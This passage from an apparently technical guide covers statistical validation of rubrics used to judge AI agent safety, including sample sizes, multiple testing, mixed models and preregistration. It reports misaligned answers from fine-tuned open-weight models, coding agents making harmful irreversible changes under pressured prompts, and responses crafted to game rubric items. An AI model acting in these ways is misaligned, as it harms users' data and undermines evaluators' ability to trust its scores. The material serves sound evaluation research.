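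The gap also varied widely between the eight questions. It was 32 points for the question about the model's wish, 30 for the one about ruling the world, and only 2 for the one about a user who has had enough of her husband. Without the top two, the average gap would be about 7 points, close to the result for the 48. If the eight were a random sample of possible questions, the 95 per cent interval for the average gap would run from about 3 to 23 points.

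Schreiber and Goldstein then used the 240 prompts on 12 open-weight models, training most of them twice with different random seeds. They found significant misalignment in 7 of 23 comparisons, when about one would be expected by chance. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it with both seeds. They report that a Benjamini-Hochberg correction reduced the seven detections to six, but based on their reported p-values, it should have kept all seven, because the largest, 0.010, is below the limit of 7 × 0.05/23, or 0.015. A Bonferroni correction would have kept six. The main finding doesn't depend on the correction, because the p-values for DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B are all below 0.001.

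Larger models showed more misalignment. The correlation across 13 models was 0.67 with average scores and 0.76 with counts of misaligned answers. The researchers also handled this choice of measure well, reporting both correlations and putting the weaker one in the main text. If they had chosen one without disclosing the other, the result would have looked like a single, stronger finding.

### The case against correcting

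Many researchers object, with some justification, that corrections discard real discoveries. In the Dundee example, the strict methods missed 26 of 30 real effects. Early in a rubric's development, keeping a useless item for another month does little harm, but the team may never return to a good item it has discarded. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in 1990 that researchers exploring data should not adjust for multiple comparisons at all, because adjusting leads them to overlook findings worth pursuing.

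*Testing*, a chapter of a statistics textbook for biologists, presents multiple testing as an opportunity because it overcomes many of the limitations of single tests. If 8 of 20 independent items have p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about one, most of those eight effects are probably real, although we can't tell which. The argument is weaker when the items are correlated, because a single coincidence can produce all eight low p-values.

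An uncorrected search is reasonable if the team treats its results as candidates and then tests them under new conditions. New transcripts from the same five prompts would mostly reproduce the quirks that made the best item look good. The team also needs to fix the item, outcome, threshold and judge prompt before the new test, ideally by preregistering them. A useless item that scored best in the search then has only a 5 per cent chance of a significant correlation in the new test, and half of those correlations will be in the wrong direction.

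A good item can also pass the fresh test with a lower correlation. With eight new prompts, an item needs a Spearman correlation of at least 0.93 if the team tests all 20 items with a Bonferroni correction, but only 0.74 if the team tests just the item it chose earlier. A team that brings three candidates forward has to correct for three tests, however many items it tried before.

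## Planning, analysing and reporting a validation study

A fresh test of an item chosen in advance needs a plan. Most faults in the imagined study of a coding agent came from choices the team made before it collected any transcripts. The team wrote five prompts, gave one judge both jobs and planned to choose the item last. With about twice as many transcripts, the same team could run a much better study.

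### Stating the claim

The team should start by writing its claim in one sentence: "Among customers' system prompts for coding agents built on this model family, those under which the agent scores higher on 'asks before doing something it cannot undo' lead to a smaller share of runs with a harmful change to files or data." This sentence fixes the unit of analysis (the prompt), the target population, the item and the outcome. A team that wants to flag dangerous transcripts from one deployed agent needs a different claim and different data.

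Lin warns of a category error at this stage: validating a language model as a research tool and then, on that basis, making claims about the model being studied. A judge's agreement with human scorers supports using the judge, but it doesn't show that the judge's scores predict what an agent will do.

The claim should also cover the setup around the model. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) treat deployed behaviour as a function of the model's weights, its scaffolding (such as prompts, memory and tools) and the context of use. They collected 180 transcripts from three models under four kinds of scaffolding, one of which told the model to help users check its answers. That scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score for such help from 0.42 to 2.00, the maximum. GPT-4o's average stayed at 0.33,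 though with only 15 transcripts per model and scaffold, the study could have missed a small change. A rubric team that worked only with Claude would have seen the item respond perfectly, while one that worked only with GPT-4o would have had almost no variation to correlate with other measures.

For the coding agent, most conditions should be graded versions of prompts that real customers write. The team also needs some ordinary transcripts to estimate the spread of scores for the range formula.

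### How many conditions

Fisher's conversion of a correlation, written here as atanh r, gives the number of conditions, n, that the study needs:

n = ((z_α + z_power) / atanh r)² + 3

For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, z_α is 1.96. For 80 per cent power, z_power is 0.84. If the true correlation is 0.5, atanh r is 0.549, so n is (2.80/0.549)² + 3, or about 29. Testing 20 items with a Bonferroni correction raises z_α to 3.02:

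| True correlation between condition averages | Conditions for one item chosen in advance | Conditions for 20 items with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 14 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 53 |
| 0.3 | 85 | 159 |

The r in the formula has to be a realistic value for the target population. If the team entered the 0.90 from its staged study, the formula would give a required sample size of only seven conditions.

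A study with enough conditions to detect a correlation may still have too few to estimate it precisely. With 29 conditions and an observed correlation of 0.50, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.16 to 0.73. Narrowing the interval to about 0.1 either side of the estimate would take roughly 220 conditions.

The team must also decide how many transcripts to collect per condition, because noise in the averages lowers the expected correlation. Suppose the true correlation is 0.7, the intraclass correlation is 0.015 for the outcome (as among the three milder prompts in the imagined study) and 0.2 for the item, and the outcome and item are unrelated among transcripts from the same prompt. With 200 transcripts per prompt, the expected correlation is 0.60, and the study needs 20 prompts, or 4,000 transcripts. With 50 per prompt, the expected correlation falls to 0.44, and the study needs 38 prompts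 but only 1,900 transcripts. Reducing the number per prompt to 25 would save only another 250 transcripts and require 66 prompts, so about 40 prompts with 50 transcripts each is a sensible plan.

If the item and the outcome are related within prompts, chance variation in a prompt's transcripts will move its item and outcome averages together. The team can avoid this by averaging the item over half of each prompt's transcripts and the outcome over the other half, though this makes the estimates less precise.

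### Separate measurement, and a study that tried it

The redesigned study needs the safeguards against shared-judge variance. Items should be scored blind, and a script should read the outcome. Where a script can't read it, the study needs a second judge for the two-by-two table.

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, separated scores from behaviour more thoroughly than most, and staged nothing. They gave 17 language models three questionnaires written for people, on sexism, racism and moral values, five times each. They then measured the same traits in ordinary tasks:

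- For sexism, each model wrote reference letters for 48 invented candidates, half of them women named Kelly and half men named Joseph. A script compared how often stereotyped words appeared.
- For racism, each model recommended neighbourhoods in ten US cities to users who said they were white or Black. The score was the gap between the two groups in the average socioeconomic standing of the recommended areas.
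- For morality, each model gave advice on 227 dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged which course of action the advice favoured.

Sixteen models followed the task instructions well enough to compare. The correlations between questionnaire answers and behaviour were negative or weakly positive for every trait. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so the models that behaved worse tended to give less prejudiced answers.

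The questionnaires had looked better when compared with one another. Sexism correlated 0.47 with racism, respect for authority correlated 0.43 with benevolent sexism (the idea that women are pure and need protection), and fairness correlated −0.37 with hostile sexism. All three correlations have the sign that psychologists find in people, and Jung and colleagues take them as confirmation. That overstates the evidence, because none of the three reaches the roughly 0.48 needed for significance with 17 models. Even so, a team that had made only these comparisons would probably have concluded that the questionnaires worked.

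The behavioural measures also have problems. The list of "communal" words, which count as stereotyped in letters about women, includes "her" and "him" but not "his", so ordinary pronouns make the letters about Kelly look stereotyped. In the housing task, the racial gap generally grew with model size, from 0.86 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to 3.21 for the 72-billion-parameter one. A small model may treat users alike partly because it lacks information about which neighbourhoods are rich. If larger models are also better at identifying acceptable questionnaire answers, size alone could produce the negative correlation.

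The sample of sixteen models from four developers was also small. By the sample-size formula, the study had 80 per cent power only for correlations of about 0.65 or more, and an observed correlation of zero would have been compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.50 to 0.50. The results are a good reason not to rely on these questionnaires, but they don't rule out a moderate positive relation for the traits where the observed correlation was weak. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt questions about sensitive topics trigger guardrails that a letter-writing task doesn't. A rubric item about how an agent talks about safety could fail for the same reason.

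### Preregistration

The team should preregister the study before it collects the main data. Lin recommends recording the prompts, the model version and settings, the analysis and the limits of the claims the team will make. The team should also name a small family of primary tests, state how it will correct for multiple testing, and label all other analyses exploratory. For the coding agent, it would specify the exact wording of one to three items, the script's definition of harm and the test of the correlation across prompts.

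If agents crash more often under pressured prompts and the team drops crashed runs, it may be dropping the most harmful ones. The team should set its exclusion rule in advance and report how many runs it excluded from each condition. It also needs a rule for transcripts in which the agent never faced an irreversible step, since the item doesn't apply to them.

Providers can update a model without notice, and Lin cites large changes in GPT-4's performance between March and June 2023. If a team runs its careful prompts one month and its pressured prompts the next, it could mistake the effect of an update for an effect of the prompts. Running all the prompts in random order prevents this.

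Rubric development takes many rounds of rewording, which seems to fit badly with preregistration, so Lin proposes registering in two stages, one for developing the instrument and one for the main experiment. The team may still depart from the plan, but should then report both the planned and revised analyses, along with any prompts it tried and abandoned.

### Held-out conditions

A team that selects rubric items using some conditions needs to test them on others, and the choice of held-out conditions determines what the test can show. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) derived rubrics from 1,000 pairs of responses in which people had preferred one to the other, then tested them on 3,000 different pairs from the same dataset. Keeping items on which the preferred response usually scored higher raised the judge's accuracy on the new pairs from 65.0 to 68.6 per cent, averaged over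 four datasets and three judges. This shows that the gain wasn't specific to the first 1,000 pairs, but not that the same items would work for other users or kinds of request.

A stricter test leaves whole groups out of the training data. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) damaged 60 expert-written rubrics in eight known ways, for example by merging items or replacing them with keyword counts. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the damage from changes in 17 measures of rubric quality. When testing it on a task, they excluded all eight damaged versions of that task's rubric from training, so that it could not benefit from training on the same rubric. The classifier was right 75.0 per cent of the time, compared with 56.7 per cent for a language model asked to name the damage. The comparison favours the classifier,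 though, because it had training examples and used changes from each undamaged original, while the language model was given only the damaged rubric.

For the coding agent, paraphrases of a prompt should stay on the same side of the split, and so should models from the same family. The team can choose items using data from all but one model family, test them on the family left out, and repeat this for each family. If the chosen items change from round to round, the results apply to the selection procedure and not to any single item.

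Splitting the data reduces power. Suppose one of 20 independent items has a true correlation of 0.5 and the rest have none. By a normal approximation, testing all 20 on 53 conditions with a Bonferroni correction finds the good item 80 per cent of the time. If the team instead uses 24 conditions to pick the best item and 29 to test it, it picks the right one about 63 per cent of the time, and its chance of both picking that item and confirming it is about 50 per cent. However, splitting gives an estimate of the correlation that selection hasn't inflated. The best compromise is probably to choose items on pilot data the team already has and keep all the new conditions for the test.

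### Two slopes in one model

A correlation across the prompts' averages answers the claim about prompts. To learn how the item works among transcripts from the same prompt as well, the team can fit a mixed model to all the transcripts:

y_ij = β₀ + β_W(x_ij − x̄_j) + β_B x̄_j + u_j + e_ij

- y_ij is the outcome for transcript i under prompt j, such as a rating of how safely the agent acted.
- x_ij is that transcript's item score, and x̄_j is the average score under its prompt.
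- β₀ is the intercept, which sets the overall level.
- β_W is the within-condition slope: how much safer a transcript is, on average, when it scores one point higher than others from the same prompt.
- β_B is the between-condition slope: how much safer a prompt is when its average score is one point higher.
- u_j is the random condition effect, the part of prompt j's safety that its average score doesn't explain. Its variance shows how much prompts differ for reasons the item misses.
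- e_ij is the remaining variation between transcripts.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the team would use the logistic version, which models the log-odds of a safe run and has no e_ij. If every prompt uses the same 20 coding tasks, the model also needs a random effect for tasks. Lin's minimal code has only random intercepts like u_j, but the team should also let β_W vary between prompts, since an item may work under pressure and fail elsewhere.

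An ordinary regression on x_ij alone would combine the between-condition and within-condition slopes into a single estimate. In the earlier example, where a reckless prompt reduced cautious wording and increased harm, the between-condition slope is 0.94 and the within-condition slope is zero.

| Within-condition slope | Between-condition slope | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | The item may help both to compare prompts and to flag transcripts |
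| Near zero | Positive | It may help to compare prompts, but the prompts may be changing score and harm separately |
| Positive | Near zero | It may help to flag transcripts from one agent, but not to choose between prompts |
| Negative | Positive | Safer prompts raise the score, but under any one prompt the agent shows the behaviour mostly when the task is risky |
| Near zero | Near zero | The item is useless if both intervals are narrow; if they are wide, the study hasn't settled anything |

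Random error in a predictor shrinks its slope. This affects the within-prompt slope more than the between-prompt slope, because a single transcript's score contains much more error than an average of 50. If only half of the within-prompt variation in scores is real, a true within-prompt slope of 0.4 will appear as 0.2. The team should therefore estimate the judge's reliability within prompts before concluding that an item works only between prompts.

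### Negative controls

A negative control is a test that should find no effect. The simplest kind is an irrelevant item, such as "uses American spelling" or "ends with a summary", which the same judge scores in the same way as the real items. Across 40 prompts, the correlations of such items with safety should scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.16. If several are near 0.5, something other than the items' content is probably producing the correlations, such as the judge's overall impression or a difference in style between prompts. The control's score has to vary between transcripts, because a correlation can't be calculated for an item that always scores the same.

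Aich and colleagues used more demanding controls to check rubric quality. For each task, they wrote three control items of each of four types: items that experts would endorse, near misses from a neighbouring field, generic statements about quality, and items from a distant field. A language model playing five expert personas then rated the real and control items for relevance to the task's objectives. A sound rubric's own items should score clearly above the near misses and the generic statements. For a coding agent, a near miss might be "checks that the query runs quickly", and a generic statement "responds professionally". These ratings are based only on an item's text, so a validation team should also correlate scores on the control items with harm.

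To test the whole analysis, the team can shuffle the condition labels, reassigning outcomes among the prompts as in the permutation test for many items, and then repeat every step, including the choice of items and thresholds. If the procedure often returns a correlation of 0.5 from shuffled data, a 0.5 from the real data means little. Shuffling individual transcripts instead would be a mistake, because with 2,000 of them most chance correlations would fall within 0.04 of zero and almost any real result would look impressive.

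### Checking the rubric's wording

Some checks need no transcripts, such as the content validity ratio, which Lawshe introduced in 1975. If n_e of N experts call an item essential, the ratio is (n_e − N/2)/(N/2), so four votes out of five give 0.6. The ratio fell steadily as Aich and colleagues replaced more of a rubric's items with keyword counts and similar proxies. Their relevance score was less trustworthy, because merging several items into one made the rubric worse but raised its average relevance.

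They also report that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to the less essential items, as judged by a panel of simulated experts. The correlations between weight and necessity averaged 0.195, with a standard deviation of about 0.30. In rubrics of about 15 items, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.27, so the ten rubrics may differ from the others only by chance.

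Roy and colleagues audited rubrics from six methods for clear wording, reliability, fit with human preferences and resistance to gaming. To test resistance to gaming, one model wrote responses meant to score well on an item while defeating its purpose. A second model scored them, and a third, which didn't see the scores, decided whether each response violated the item's intent. Rewriting the items that were easiest to game reduced the share of successful attacks from 46.4 to 36.0 per cent and hardly changed agreement between judges. These rates are approximate, since human annotators confirmed only 72.7 per cent of the violations that the third model identified.

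None of the six methods was best at everything. Judges agreed fairly well on rubrics from a method called Inverse CAI (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but 52 per cent of attacks on them succeeded. Auto-Rubric had lower agreement (0.32), but only 30 per cent of attacks succeeded. Clearer wording didn't guarantee better predictions either. AutoRule's items passed about two of five wording checks on average and PReMISE's original items passed about four, yet AutoRule's rubrics predicted human preferences more accurately (68.2 against 65.0 per cent). Wording checks can weed out bad items with little effort, but they can't replace testing rubrics against the outcome.

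### Judging a finished study

Someone reading another team's validation study can look for these faults:

| Fault | Sign in the report | Figure to ask for | Claim still allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme conditions | A prompt that orders misbehaviour, and few cases in the middle | Standard deviation of scores in the study and in ordinary use | The item responds to large differences in behaviour |
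| Too few conditions | Thousands of transcripts but a handful of prompts | An interval based on the number of prompts | These prompts differed in this way |
| Mixed levels | One correlation across all transcripts | Within- and between-condition slopes | The score sorts this particular mix of transcripts |
| One judge for both measurements | The same model produced the scores and the outcome | The correlation when a script or another judge measures the outcome | One judge's two opinions agree |
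| Visible condition | The judge's input includes the system prompt | Scores for the same transcripts with the prompts swapped | The judge's scores differ between conditions |
| Item restates the outcome | One act lowers the score and counts as harm | The correlation with harm that happens after the scored part | Two measures of the same conduct agree |
| Best of many | One item reported from a long rubric | The number of analyses tried, and the result on held-out conditions | The item is worth testing |
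| Only staged behaviour | No unprompted cases | AUC and sensitivity on unprompted cases | The rubric detects behaviour that someone has induced |
| One model family | All the models share a developer | The result for a family left out of development | The finding applies to the models tested |

Studies often have several faults at once, and then only the narrowest of the allowed claims applies. For example, a study that uses five extreme prompts and one judge for everything can show only that the judge's two opinions agreed across those prompts.

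### When the budget covers six conditions

Six conditions can't support a general claim about prompts. The study would have 80 per cent power only if the true correlation were at least 0.92. If it were 0.7, the chance of a significant result would be only about one in three. Even an observed correlation of 0.90 would have a confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.99.

The team should keep the steps that need few resources: the one-sentence claim, a single item chosen in advance, blind scoring, an outcome measured by a script, preregistration and a sample of ordinary transcripts. It should drop the search through 20 items or label it exploratory, and stick to one model. The six prompts should be plausible and graded, because six is too few to use two on extremes.

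Researchers may also be wise to make the claim about transcripts their main one. If each of 200 ordinary transcripts comes from a different coding task, the study has 80 per cent power to detect a within-prompt correlation of about 0.2. Harm would be harder to study, because a 6 per cent rate would give only 12 harmful transcripts. A graded safety rating, or a milder and more common outcome such as changing files the user didn't mention, would provide more information.

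A fair report of a positive result across the six prompts would be: "In 1,200 runs of this version of the model under six system prompts, prompts with higher average scores on the item tended to have fewer harmful runs. Six prompts are too few to estimate how well the item would predict harm under other prompts, and we tested no other models." If the item also predicted safety ratings among the ordinary transcripts, the team could add: "Under the ordinary prompt, runs that scored higher on the item received better safety ratings." The team should give the estimate and its interval after each statement, and avoid calling the rubric "validated" without naming the model and the prompts.
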